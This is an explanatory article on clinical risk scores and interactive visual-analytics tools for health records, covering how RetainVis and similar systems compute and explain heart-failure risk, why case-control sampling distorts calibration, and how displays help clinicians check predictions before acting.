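# Clinicians, interactive risk tools and the dangers of fully automatic diagnosis

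## Clinical risk scores, visual analytics and the question of who decides

A clinical risk score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. Software computes it from the patient's stored medical history. A doctor can weigh the score alongside other evidence, or a hospital can set a rule that a high score triggers a test or referral and a low score triggers no action. Visual analytics, a field of computing, combines automated analysis with interactive displays. In medicine, its tools let clinicians examine a score before anyone acts on it. They can see which parts of the history raised the score, how it changes when the history changes, and sometimes where the model has gone wrong. Fully automatic diagnosis skips that inspection, which saves clinicians time but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

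### From a record to a score

Clinical risk scores and visual analytics draw on electronic health records, which store a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, treatments and prescriptions. *Reflections on interactive visualization of electronic health records* (Arleo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the large-scale move from paper to electronic records to the early 2000s. The records have since grown too large for anyone to read in full. *Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer's slide presentation from IBM Research, described databases with thousands or millions of patients, more than ten years of data on each, and tens of thousands of distinct features.

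A prediction model works on a much less detailed version of this history. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) used records from South Korea's national health insurance service and reduced each visit to a date and a list of codes, one for every diagnosis, treatment or prescription. A 70-year-old woman, for example, might have five visits in six months. At the first, her doctor enters codes for high blood pressure and bisoprolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug. The third visit adds a code for ischaemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle. The last two visits are close together.

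The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its developers use a computer to adjust these numbers until the formula's outputs fit the known later diagnoses of past patients as closely as possible. Given the woman's codes and dates, the finished model returns, say, 0.30 for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. If the model is good, about 30 of every 100 patients with that score will receive the diagnosis in the period the model covers. Her doctor cannot tell from the score whether she will be one of them.

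### How a score can be wrong

If a hospital wants the score to trigger an action, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart, it has to choose a threshold score above which it flags a patient. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 patients and a threshold of 0.2.

| | Develop heart failure | Do not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 0.2) | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
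| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm. Those 95 patients get a scan they did not need, and probably some worry. A false negative, or Type II error, is a missed case, and a clinic that relied on the score alone would send those 10 people home. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Even with these rates, only 40 of the 135 flagged patients (about 30%) develop the disease. Healthy patients outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

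A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. At 0.5, the same model might raise only 19 false alarms but miss 25 cases. The right threshold depends on what follows the flag. A low one makes sense if the next step is a cheap and harmless test, and a higher one if it is a risky treatment. A threshold of 0.5 is not inherently better than any other. Kwon and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of real cases caught against the share of alarms that are correct. They found it near 0.2, though they would have preferred a clean split around 0.5.

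Sensitivity and specificity describe a model at a single threshold. Discrimination is a broader measure of how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Researchers often measure it by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. For a model that predicts heart failure, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will develop it has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

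A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, so that of patients scored 20%, about 20% have the outcome. Suppose a fault halves every score from a well-calibrated model. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUC, so a developer who checked only the AUC would miss the fault. But a woman with a true risk of 30% would now score 15% and fall below a threshold of 20%.

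### Why the founders of visual analytics wanted a person in the analysis

Visual analytics began in intelligence analysis, outside medicine. In 2004, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security chartered the National Visualization and Analytics Center to help intelligence analysts cope with more data than they could read. The center's research agenda, *Illuminating the Path* (2005), defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". It based its case for human judgment on evidence that was incomplete, inconsistent and possibly deceptive, and on situations that changed while analysts were still working. The aim was to help analysts make good judgments in limited time.

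Medical records are often incomplete and inconsistent, though they are seldom deceptive in the way that worried counter-terrorism analysts. Kwon and colleagues point out that uneven recording habits can create artificial patterns in the data, which a badly trained model may amplify.

Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) made a more general argument in *Visual Analytics*. They argued that fully automated analysis works reliably only for well-defined, well-understood problems. They also noted that an automated method contains its creators' knowledge but cannot communicate it, which matters most when a decision turns out to be wrong and someone has to examine how it was made. They recommended finding the best algorithm for a task, identifying the point beyond which automation fails, and building the interactive display around the part that cannot be automated. The user was to be "the ultimate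 authority" over the direction of the analysis.

Keim and colleagues give no reason to keep a person in a diagnostic task that is well defined and well understood, so their argument leaves plenty of room for automation. Much of the disagreement over automatic diagnosis is therefore about which tasks meet that description. Looking for one disease in one standard type of photograph fits it better than forecasting heart failure from years of miscellaneous codes. Authority over an analysis is also narrower than authority over a patient's care, since someone may direct every step of the analysis and have no say in what the hospital does with the result.

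### From timelines to prediction

Early displays of patient records came before the field had a name, and they made no predictions. *Machine Learning and Visualization in Clinical Decision Support* (Levy-Fix, Kuperman and Elhadad, 2019) cites, as one example, a 1994 design by Powsner and Tufte that summarized a patient's laboratory results, medications, vital signs and imaging in small graphs. *LifeLines* (Plaisant, Milash and colleagues, 1996) drew several kinds of personal history, including court records, as timelines on a single screen. A second *LifeLines* paper (Plaisant, Mushlin and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to computerized patient records. Dots and horizontal lines stood for problems, diagnoses, test results and medications, and color and thickness marked significance or relationships. Doctors could zoom in for detail.

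Later tools added computation. CareFlow, one of the systems Perer presented, starts from a single patient with heart failure and searches the database for similar patients, 300 of them in his example. It aligns their records at the date of diagnosis and draws the sequences of drugs they then received, marking which sequences ended in hospitalization and which in a well-managed condition. By 2015 the literature was large, and *Visual analytics in healthcare* (Caban and Gotz, 2015) introduced a review that sorted more than 800 articles.

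Many of these researchers meet at the Visual Analytics in Healthcare workshop, which brings together people who design displays and people who know clinical data. It began in 2010 and alternates between a visualization conference and the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association. At the sixteenth edition, in 2025, more than 40 participants wrote down what they saw as the field's main challenges. Bernard, Gotz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Centered Grand Challenges in Visual Analytics for Healthcare*, counted 155 statements, of which 69 concerned AI. The largest group of those, 23, dealt with how people and AI systems work together, including the worry that clinicians who become supervisors of software will lose their own skills. Other statements concerned excessive trust in AI, even among experts. The participants were academics, from doctoral students to professors,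 so the tally reflects researchers' concerns more than hospital practice.

### Who decides

Clinical decision support usually means software that informs or advises a clinician who makes the decision. Levy-Fix and colleagues divide these tools by what they produce. Some look up publications relevant to a patient, some reorganize or summarize the record, and some issue alerts or recommendations. Their 2019 review of 244 papers found that the mature alert systems mostly ran on rules that experts had written by hand, while tools that combined machine learning with interactive displays for organizing patient data were still prototypes. The division is useful for designers, but an alert can leave a doctor with a great deal of discretion or hardly any. Who decides depends on the step between the software's output and the patient.

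At one end, the software only informs the doctor, who sees 0.30 beside the rest of the woman's record and decides what to make of it. Heart, Padman and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of this kind for heart-failure patients at a large Israeli hospital, described in *On Intelligence Augmentation and Visual Analytics to Enhance Clinical Decision Support Systems*. It shows how changing a risk factor such as blood pressure would alter the predicted chance of death, and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. They chose this design partly because physicians had been reluctant to use systems that seemed to check or prescribe their actions.

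In a second arrangement, the software proposes a heart scan when the score crosses the threshold, and a doctor accepts or declines. This may protect against false alarms but not missed cases. In the table above, a doctor who reviews every recommendation sees 135 patients and can reject some of the 95 false alarms. The 10 missed cases produce no recommendation, so someone would also have to look at patients the system did not flag to find them.

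Finally, a diagnostic system can be autonomous, meaning that its result takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. For example, the output alone may determine whether a patient has a scan or goes home. People still choose the threshold, decide which patients the system may handle and answer for its overall performance. The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp, and one published scale of clinical autonomy has five levels.

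Arleo and colleagues call keeping a person "in the loop" the core philosophy of visual analytics wherever replacing people through automation would cause serious harm. The phrase covers very different amounts of control. It applies to a doctor who examines the patient and forms a view before consulting the score, but also to one who has 135 recommendations to clear in a morning and sees little more than the score and an "accept" button. The second doctor can formally overrule the software but lacks the time, and perhaps the independent evidence, to do so. Some researchers prefer "AI-in-the-loop", a reversal that Bernard and colleagues take up as a way to keep agency and accountability with people. The new name does not determine how much the person can see or whether an objection has any effect.

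Kwon and colleagues, a team of visualization, AI and medical researchers, designed RetainVis to give users an unusual amount of control. They built it to predict heart failure and, in a separate test, cataract. It uses a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes events in sequence. Users can see how much each visit and each medical code contributed to a patient's score, edit the record to see how the score changes, or tell the model to give certain codes more weight.

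The team illustrated the tool with a case study about a fictitious data analyst named Jane. She finds a patient who developed heart failure but whom the model had given a very low score, and she sets out to correct it. She comes away aware of "the danger of purely automatic solutions" and of the importance of collaboration between humans and machines. Kwon and colleagues later add in their own voice that even a very accurate model can miss a serious condition, and that relying on it alone is risky because doctors bear full responsibility for what happens to the patient.

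## How a patient record becomes a risk score, and what the number means

RetainEX, the model inside RetainVis, computes a risk score from a patient's dated visits. It is based on an earlier model, *RETAIN*, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed to be as accurate as a recurrent neural network but as readable as logistic regression. Logistic regression is an older method that multiplies each of a patient's characteristics by a fixed weight and adds up the results. RETAIN also adds up weighted values, but it uses a neural network to compute new weights for each patient. Choi and colleagues tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients. Kwon and colleagues kept this design for RetainEX but changed several parts of it.

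### From a list of visits to a number

The computation starts by turning each visit into a row of 1,400 zeros and ones, with one position for each medical code: 500 treatments, 268 diagnoses and 632 prescriptions. A position holds 1 if the code appears at that visit and 0 if not. For the 70-year-old woman's first visit, the positions for high blood pressure and bisoprolol hold a 1 and nearly all the others hold a 0. Kwon and colleagues got down to 1,400 codes by grouping diagnoses into broad categories and dropping the rarer treatments and drugs, which had numbered more than 7,000 and 3,800 respectively. The row also leaves out test results, so a code can show that she had a glucose test but not what her glucose level was.

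For each visit, the model also receives the number of days since the previous one in three forms: the number itself, 1 divided by it, and a value that shrinks more slowly than the second as the gap grows. Several visits in one week may mean something different from the same visits spread over six months, and the three forms give the model different ways to represent that.

The model then replaces each code with a list of numbers called an embedding (the team tried lengths of 64, 128 and 256). Training sets these numbers, and codes that play similar roles in the prediction can end up with similar lists. The model adds the embeddings of all the codes at a visit to get a numerical description of that visit. RetainEX has two embeddings for every code, one for computing the weights and one for the final sum. This separation allows a user's feedback to change how much a code counts without changing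 the weights.

Two recurrent networks compute the weights, known as attention. One produces a single number, α, for each visit, and these add up to 1 across all visits. The other produces a list of numbers, β, for each visit, with one entry for each position in the embedding. Both networks process the visits forwards and backwards, so the weight on a visit in March can depend on what happened in June. RETAIN processed visits only backwards, from the latest to the earliest.

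Finally, the model multiplies each visit's description by its β and its α, adds up the visits, and reduces the result to one number, *s*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns *s* into a score between 0 and 1. An *s* of 0 gives 0.5, an *s* of 2 gives 0.88, and an *s* of −2 gives 0.12.

Training reduces a penalty for wrong scores. For a patient who did develop heart failure, the penalty is 0.11 if the score was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

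### What a contribution score measures

The last steps involve only multiplication and addition, so *s* splits exactly into one part for each code at each visit. Kwon and colleagues call these parts contribution scores. For code *c* at visit *t*, the formula is:

s(t,c) = α(t) · w_out · (W_emb^b[:,c] ⊙ β(t))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s(t,c) | contribution of code *c* at visit *t* |
| α(t) | weight of the whole visit |
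| W_emb^b[:,c] | the code's embedding for the final sum (column *c* of a table with one column per code) |
| β(t) | the visit's weights, one for each position in the embedding |
| ⊙ | multiplication position by position |
| w_out | a fixed list of weights, the same for every patient, that reduces the result to one number |

Suppose embeddings had only two positions, and bisoprolol's was (1.5, −0.5). If β for the visit is (0.8, 0.2), multiplying position by position gives (1.2, −0.1). The dot product with a w_out of (1, 2) is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Multiplying that by an α of 0.4 gives a contribution of 0.4.

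Contributions add up on the scale of *s*, the logarithm of the odds. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a score of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.) A contribution of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If the woman's score is 0.30, removing the bisoprolol term from the sum would lower her score to 0.22. Deleting bisoprolol from her record might well give a different score, because the networks would then recompute α and β for every visit.

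The published formula has no constant term, so a patient whose contributions cancel out scores 0.5. Most people in the training data did not develop heart failure, so their contributions have to add up to well below zero. Some of that negative weight presumably falls on common, harmless codes. A negative contribution is therefore poor evidence that an item protects the patient.

Kwon and colleagues averaged the contributions over patients who developed heart failure, and the ranking depended on how they took the average. Per patient, high blood pressure contributed 0.532, the most of any diagnosis, and bisoprolol contributed 0.156. Per entry in the record, bisoprolol contributed 0.523 and high blood pressure only 0.134. The rankings differ mostly because these patients had about four entries each for high blood pressure, but fewer than one entry for bisoprolol per three patients. Either item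 could fairly be given to a clinician who asks which matters most.

The team compared the highest-ranking codes with the medical literature and found that many had known links to heart failure, which is some reassurance that the model did not rely mainly on quirks in the data. But the list also includes a 24-hour blood-pressure examination, at 0.278 per entry, and a blood-clotting test, at 0.299. These tests don't weaken the heart, but doctors order them for patients they are already concerned about, so part of what the model detects may be a doctor's suspicion. Prescriptions raise the same problem, which becomes serious when someone edits a record to see what effect a drug would have.

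### The data and the results

The Korean insurance records covered about 1.4 million sampled people in 2014 and 2015. Kwon and colleagues took patients whose first heart-failure diagnosis came after the end of June, discarded every visit after June, and dropped anyone with fewer than five visits. For each of the 5,730 remaining cases, they chose ten patients without the diagnosis as controls, all of the same sex and age group and with a similar number of visits. They used 65% of the resulting 63,030 patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 25% for testing.

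| Model | AUC, heart failure | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | 0.906 | 0.694 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.729 |
| RetainEX without time between visits | 0.946 | 0.769 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.818 |

Average precision is the share of flagged patients who are real cases, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. In the team's other test, on cataract, RetainEX had an AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.959 for RETAIN. Kwon and colleagues credit the second embedding with the part of the improvement that did not come from timing. But RetainEX also processes visits in both directions, unlike the original RETAIN, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

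The same model can do much worse elsewhere. *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2020), which presents a similar tool, tested RETAIN on a different database, with three controls per case. RETAIN's AUC for heart failure was 0.77 when the records ran to seven days before the diagnosis and 0.70 when they stopped 120 days before. Prediction is easier close to the diagnosis, when symptoms and tests are accumulating. Kwon and colleagues left no gap between the record and the diagnosis, so a patient diagnosed in the first week of July could have had a record full of heart tests from late June.

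Some of their cases may not have been new. *Exploring the prevalence and characteristics of adverse drug events among older adults* (Choi, Kim and Suh, 2022) used the same Korean source and explains that it draws different patients each year, so researchers cannot follow anyone from one year to the next. A patient with long-standing heart failure whose first code for it in the sample year came in August would look like a new case. The high contribution of carvedilol, a standard heart-failure drug, fits this possibility, though doctors also prescribe it for high blood pressure.

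### Record models in 2026

Older methods remain in use beside newer ones. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional strategies for disease onset prediction* (John, 2024) describes logistic regression and gradient boosting as long-standing, reliable tools for clinical prediction. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. John tested both methods against newer neural networks on dementia, bipolar disorder and lung cancer. Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) used both methods, along with a simple neural network, to predict early-onset gastrointestinal cancer in *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*.

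Other researchers use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026) trained one on two years of records per patient. They first trained it to fill in entries they had hidden, and then to predict severe asthma attacks.

A general-purpose language model can also comment on a patient's history, but Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue against using one in place of a model validated on one task. Their evidence includes a test in which five such models disagreed about a head scan, and one mistook a blocked vessel for a bleed. The test used a single scan, and it is weak evidence of how well these models would handle a list of codes.

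### Why 0.97 need not mean a 97% risk

In the case study with the fictitious analyst Jane, one group of 564 patients had an average score of 0.97, which Kwon and colleagues took as a sign that the model explained them well. All 564 came from a set of 3,724 patients diagnosed with heart failure. The training data had the same number of cases (40,964 patients divided by 11), so the team had probably trained the model on these same people. A doctor whose new patient scores 0.97 needs to know how many people without the disease score that high, which can't be worked out from an average over diagnosed patients.

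Because of the one-to-ten sampling, about 9% of patients in the training data (one in eleven) were cases, and the model's scores reflect that rate. If only 1% of eligible patients in ordinary practice received a first diagnosis in the next six months, the scores would be far too high.

The correction is short. A patient's odds of disease are the product of two numbers. One is the odds before anyone looks at the record. The other is how many times more common such a record is among cases than among everyone else. Choosing ten controls per case fixes the starting odds at 1/10. In a population with a 1% incidence they are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. If the controls are otherwise typical, the second number stays the same, so:

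corrected odds = score's odds × (0.01/0.99) / (1/10)

This multiplies the odds by about 0.10. A score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.15, a risk of about 13%. A score of 0.97 has odds of 32.3, which become 3.3, a risk of about 77%. The woman's score of 0.30 would mean a risk of about 4% if it came from RetainEX.

| Score | Risk if incidence is 0.5% | Risk if incidence is 1% | Risk if incidence is 2% |
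|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.30 | 2.1% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.60 | 7% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.97 | 62% | 77% | 87% |

The 1% is an assumption. The 5,730 cases are about 0.4% of a sample of 1.4 million, but the model covers only people with at least five visits in six months, and the rate among them must be higher.

Recent studies have found this inflation in practice. In Fan and colleagues' study, the true two-year incidence was 0.12% to 0.17%, but cases made up about 9% of their samples, which had ten matched controls per case. When they applied their models to later patients at the natural rate, the raw scores greatly overestimated the risk. Recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies helped but left some error. At an incidence of 0.15%, the formula above would reduce a score of 0.97 to about 33%.

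Xie and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same kinds of data in two ways. One version used a cohort of all eligible patients, 6.5% of whom had an attack within a year. The other used a sample in which about 22% were cases. The second version gave much higher probabilities and had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.70 for the cohort version. Adding more cases does not by itself raise the AUC, which only compares cases with non-cases. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because each case's record in the second sample ran right up to the attack. Kwon and colleagues cut every record at the end of June, so this effect probably raised their AUC less.

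### What matching does to the correction

The formula assumes that the controls are typical of people without the disease. Kwon and colleagues' controls are not, because the team matched them to the cases by age, sex and number of visits. Heart failure mostly affects older people, so the controls are also older than the general population. In the training data, a 45-year-old and an 80-year-old both belong to groups with exactly one case for every ten controls, so the data can't show that the older patient starts with a higher risk.

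A single incidence of 1% is therefore the wrong correction for almost everyone. The starting odds should come from people of the patient's own age, sex and visit count. If the incidence in a younger man's group is 0.1%, a score of 0.60 means a risk of about 1.5%. If the incidence in an older woman's group is 4%, the same score means a risk of 38%. These incidences are invented, but the size of the difference is realistic enough to matter. A display that showed 0.60 for both patients would make their risks look equal, though one might need a scan and the other probably would not.

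This problem can be fixed. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, a systematic review, notes that researchers can calculate absolute risks from a case-control sample if the cases and controls come from a defined larger group (a "nested" sample). The Korean cases and controls came from one national sample, so anyone with access to the full sample could calculate the incidence in each matched group.

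Two other assumptions are harder to check. The scores must be calibrated within the matched sample for the correction to make them calibrated outside it. Cases in practice must also resemble those in the training data, which means they must be coded in the same way and include the same mix of early and late disease.

The sampling also affects some of the published performance figures. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With one case for every ten controls, that gives 0.8 true alarms for every 0.5 false ones, so 62% of alarms are correct. At an incidence of 1%, the same threshold gives 0.8 true alarms for about every 5 false ones, so only 14% are correct. The average precision of 0.818 would fall for the same reason. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues in general for correcting this by counting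 each control as many times as the number of people it represents, which would be 9.9 here.

### The threshold near 0.2

A low F1 threshold is normal, although Kwon and colleagues saw theirs, near 0.2, as a weakness, and a reader might take it to mean that the model gives low scores even to patients who are ill. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if scores are calibrated, the threshold with the best F1 is half that F1. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect model. Xie and colleagues' cohort version, for example, had an F1 of about 0.22 at its better cut-offs, and its best threshold was 0.13. Their case-control version, which differed only in its sampling, peaked at 0.37.

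The same rule casts some doubt on RetainEX's calibration. An average precision of 0.818 requires a best F1 of at least about 0.66, so if the scores were calibrated, the best threshold would be 0.33 or higher. A threshold near 0.2 suggests that the model's middling scores were somewhat too low within the matched sample, even though the sampling makes them too high for ordinary practice. This evidence is weak because F1 often changes little over a wide range of thresholds. Still, the corrected risks above are rough estimates at best.

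F1 does not account for what happens to patients. A hospital could instead choose its cutoff by deciding how many needless scans it would accept to avoid one missed case. If it would accept nine, it should scan everyone whose risk is above 10%. With an incidence of 1%, a 10% risk corresponds to a raw RetainEX score of 0.52. A hospital that used a cutoff of 0.2 would scan people whose risk was as low as about 2.5%.

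The AUC is no help with any of this, since the correction leaves the order of the patients intact.

### What a clinician can check at the bedside

A doctor who sees a score of 0.30 can check what went into it. She can ask whether the patient actually takes the bisoprolol, whether the ischaemic heart disease was a confirmed diagnosis or a code entered to justify a test, and whether the dates are right. If the tool shows contribution scores, she can see whether the items that raised the score make medical sense. If the score rests on a wrong code, she can easily dismiss it. She can also get evidence from outside the model by examining the patient or ordering an ultrasound scan.

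The score can be wrong even when the inputs and their contributions look plausible. The woman's record looks the same whether 0.30 means a risk of 30% or 4%. A doctor can't quickly learn the true risk from experience either. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients with a score of 0.30 and learns what happened to all of them. Plausibly, 2 to 10 of them could develop heart failure if the true risk is 30%, and 0 to 6 if it is 15%, so a result of 4 would fit both.

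Calibration can also differ between groups of patients. *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer*, a systematic review, describes a model whose developers tested it in three groups. In two, the predicted number of cases was within 10% of the real number. In the third, the model predicted only 55 cases for every 100 that occurred. A doctor treating that third group could not have noticed this from individual patients. Discrimination can also get worse. Toma and Yusupov cite a review of image-reading models in radiology, most of which lost some performance when researchers tested them on outside data.

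A zero in the model's input can mean that the patient never had a condition, or that another hospital treated it and the code is in a different system. Lin, Jin and colleagues warn that care outside a record system can bias studies that rely on it. South Korea's national insurer covers nearly everyone, so its records have fewer of these gaps than a single hospital's would. A model trained on insurance records and then installed in one hospital would receive more false zeros than it did in training. A doctor can ask her patient about treatment elsewhere, but she cannot tell how gaps in thousands of other records have affected the model's performance.

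Most of the people who could supply the missing evidence work away from the bedside. Developers can publish how they sampled patients and how well the scores match observed risks in each age group. Insurers can provide the incidence. They can also link their claims to hospital records to find care the hospital did not record, as Lin and colleagues did with two American systems. The hospital's analysts can run the model on past patients, without showing anyone the scores, and compare the scores with what happened. They would have to repeat this as patients and coding habits change, which is part of the monitoring that Xie and colleagues call essential.

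Even a large hospital may have too few cases to check the scores fully. With 10,000 eligible patients and a six-month incidence of 1%, it would see about 100 new diagnoses in that time. That is enough to discover that the scores are several times too high on average, but probably not enough to determine what a score of 0.97 means.

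## Displays that let a clinician check a score

A doctor who sees only the number 0.30 beside a patient's name can accept it or ignore it. To check it, she needs to see how the risk has changed over time, what raised it, where each piece of data came from, what happened to similar patients, and how uncertain the estimate is, and compare this evidence with what she already knows. A display of one patient's data can help her find a wrong code, a faulty measurement or a prediction that rests on something medically irrelevant, but it can't show whether the scores are calibrated.

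### What clinicians found missing

In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied why doctors struggled with existing explanations of model predictions. They worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China, who had an average of 17 years of experience. Their models predicted complications after heart surgery from the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had developed them. The team interviewed the clinicians about a mock-up, built a prototype, watched three of them use it, and found three obstacles.

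One problem was that clinicians did not recognize the model's features. During an operation, monitors record a child's pulse many times, and the model replaces those readings with a few summary numbers, such as their average or the slope of a line fitted to them. A surgeon who reads pulse charts every day may not know whether a given slope is high or what a high slope would imply.

The explanations also lacked context, because they listed features without linking to the readings behind them. One clinician said finding these by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. Finally, the clinicians had no cohort evidence. They knew the normal range for a pulse, but there was no published range for its slope, so they wanted to see values from comparable patients.

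RetainEX uses medical codes, which are more familiar to doctors than slopes. But a code for bisoprolol still does not show why the drug was prescribed or how many similar patients take it.

### Risk over time

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, built a tool called AICare after clinicians told them that a single score did not show how the disease had progressed. AICare calculates the risk at every visit and plots it as a line. The line shows the chance of dying within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the chance of preterm birth for women pregnant with more than one baby. A doctor can lay a test result, such as albumin or hemoglobin, over the line and read the values at each visit.

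A change in the plotted line gives the clinician a date to investigate. If a score of 0.30 has barely moved for a year, she might look for a long-standing condition, but if it was 0.10 last week, she can look for what happened since. One doctor in training said that seeing a drop in hemoglobin helped her quickly connect it with an event such as bleeding.

But every point on the line is still the model's output, so a steady line does not make the score more reliable. Gaps in the data can also be hard to see. The team filled some missing test results by repeating the last known value, so a flat stretch could mean that albumin was stable or that nobody measured it. An obstetrician who used AICare raised doubts about this kind of filling.

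### The items behind the score

RetainVis takes its contribution scores directly from the sum that produces the risk score. VBridge's models do not produce their scores from such a sum, so it has to estimate contributions afterwards using SHAP, a method based on a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

Suppose a model estimates a 25% risk for a child it has no information about. The estimate is 40% if the model receives only the information that surgery was long, 35% if it receives only a high level of lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), and 60% if it receives both. Adding the length of surgery first raises the estimate by 15 points, and adding it after lactate raises it by 25. SHAP assigns the length of surgery the average of these, 20 points. Lactate gets 15 points by the same method. Together they account for the 35 points between 25% and 60%.

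Because these contributions can be added together, VBridge can show one total for everything that happened during surgery and let the clinician open it to see the parts. DG-Viz, presented in *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records*, goes beyond the patient's record by displaying a network of known medical relationships, such as one disease causing another, which its model also uses. A doctor can see whether medical knowledge supports a link, though a link that holds in general may not apply to her patient.

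Doctors mostly judge such lists by whether the items make medical sense. A senior kidney specialist distrusted AICare when it gave high importance to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought it did not belong. Another doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". Either doctor could have been wrong, because an unexpected item may be a quirk of the data or something the doctor has overlooked, and its place on the list does not show which.

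### The record behind each item

In VBridge, lines on the screen connect each feature to the readings it came from. One of the six clinicians used them to review the case of a two-month-old with a high predicted risk of heart complications. High lactate contributed to the prediction, and he suspected that the heart-lung machine had caused it. The pulse readings showed the machine taking over at about 3:00 p.m., but lactate was already high at 3:11, too soon for the machine to have caused it. He noticed a sudden fall in the pulse at about 2:30 and decided that this emergency was the more likely cause.

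When he asked the tool which part of the pulse record had influenced the model, it mostly highlighted the period on the machine. He thought the model should have given weight to the earlier fall as well, but he still judged the prediction trustworthy. The original record helped him reject his own first explanation and see a weakness in the model's.

Original readings can reveal bad data too. Cheng and colleagues traced one apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor.

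Another clinician in the study, with 20 years of experience, examined an 11-month-old and saw no solid sign of trouble, but the model predicted lung complications. She came to agree with the prediction after looking at the features behind it, including two blood measurements she would not normally have considered. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the child developed complications, so it is unclear whether the tool corrected her or led her to abandon a sound judgment.

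Links to the record also make a tool's suggestions faster to review. In *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this with written hospital records. Their software looks for diagnoses that doctors confirmed during a hospital stay but left off the discharge list, not for diseases the doctors failed to recognize. These omissions can reduce what insurers pay the hospital. For every suggestion, the software highlights the passages that mention the diagnosis.

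In one case the tool wrongly suggested that a patient with newly diagnosed diabetes had retinal disease. The highlighted passage was a request for an eye specialist to check for the disease, so anyone who reads it can reject the suggestion in seconds.

The team compared two ways of reviewing 62 records, which contained 129 missing diagnoses. A doctor working alone took about 24 minutes per record and found 77.6% of them. When a doctor instead checked the software's suggestions, each record took 2.3 minutes, and 97.9% of the accepted suggestions were correct, compared with 80.8% of the diagnoses made by the doctor alone. But the doctor found only 53.9% of the missing diagnoses this way, or about 70 instead of 100. The highlighted passages helped the doctor reject false suggestions, but not find diagnoses that the software had never suggested. The test was a simulation, and a reviewer with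 more time could use the tool and still read the whole record.

### Comparable patients

*Precision Risk Analysis of Cancer Therapy with Interactive Nomograms and Survival Plots* (Marai, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for cancer of the larynx that shows a patient beside the five most similar people in a hospital's records. In the paper's example, a woman has a tumor in the most advanced size category, T4. Two of the five have better estimated survival, and the display shows that their tumors were in a lower category, T3. A cancer doctor can then judge whether that explains the difference.

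The survival figures beside those five patients are also the model's estimates, so they can't confirm the woman's estimate. The actual outcomes of similar patients are better evidence, and the tool plots those separately for larger groups. But the records cover treatment between 1983 and 2011, and a patient today may receive different care.

VBridge compares a child with a group that the clinician chooses, such as infants of the same age, and marks any value outside the range for those who had no complications. Cheng and colleagues define this range as the 95% confidence interval of the group's average. Taken literally, that would be a serious mistake, because such an interval shows how precisely the average is known rather than where most healthy children fall, and it narrows as the group grows.

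In the two-month-old's case, the comparison group had 550 infants without complications. If their average pulse were 130 and about 95% of them fell between 101 and 159, the confidence interval of the average would run from about 129 to 131. Using that interval as the normal range, the display would mark more than nine in ten healthy infants as abnormal. Many readings in the published examples appear as normal, so the software probably used a wider range than the paper describes. Either way, a clinician who sees a red arrow needs to know which range it refers to.

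### Uncertainty

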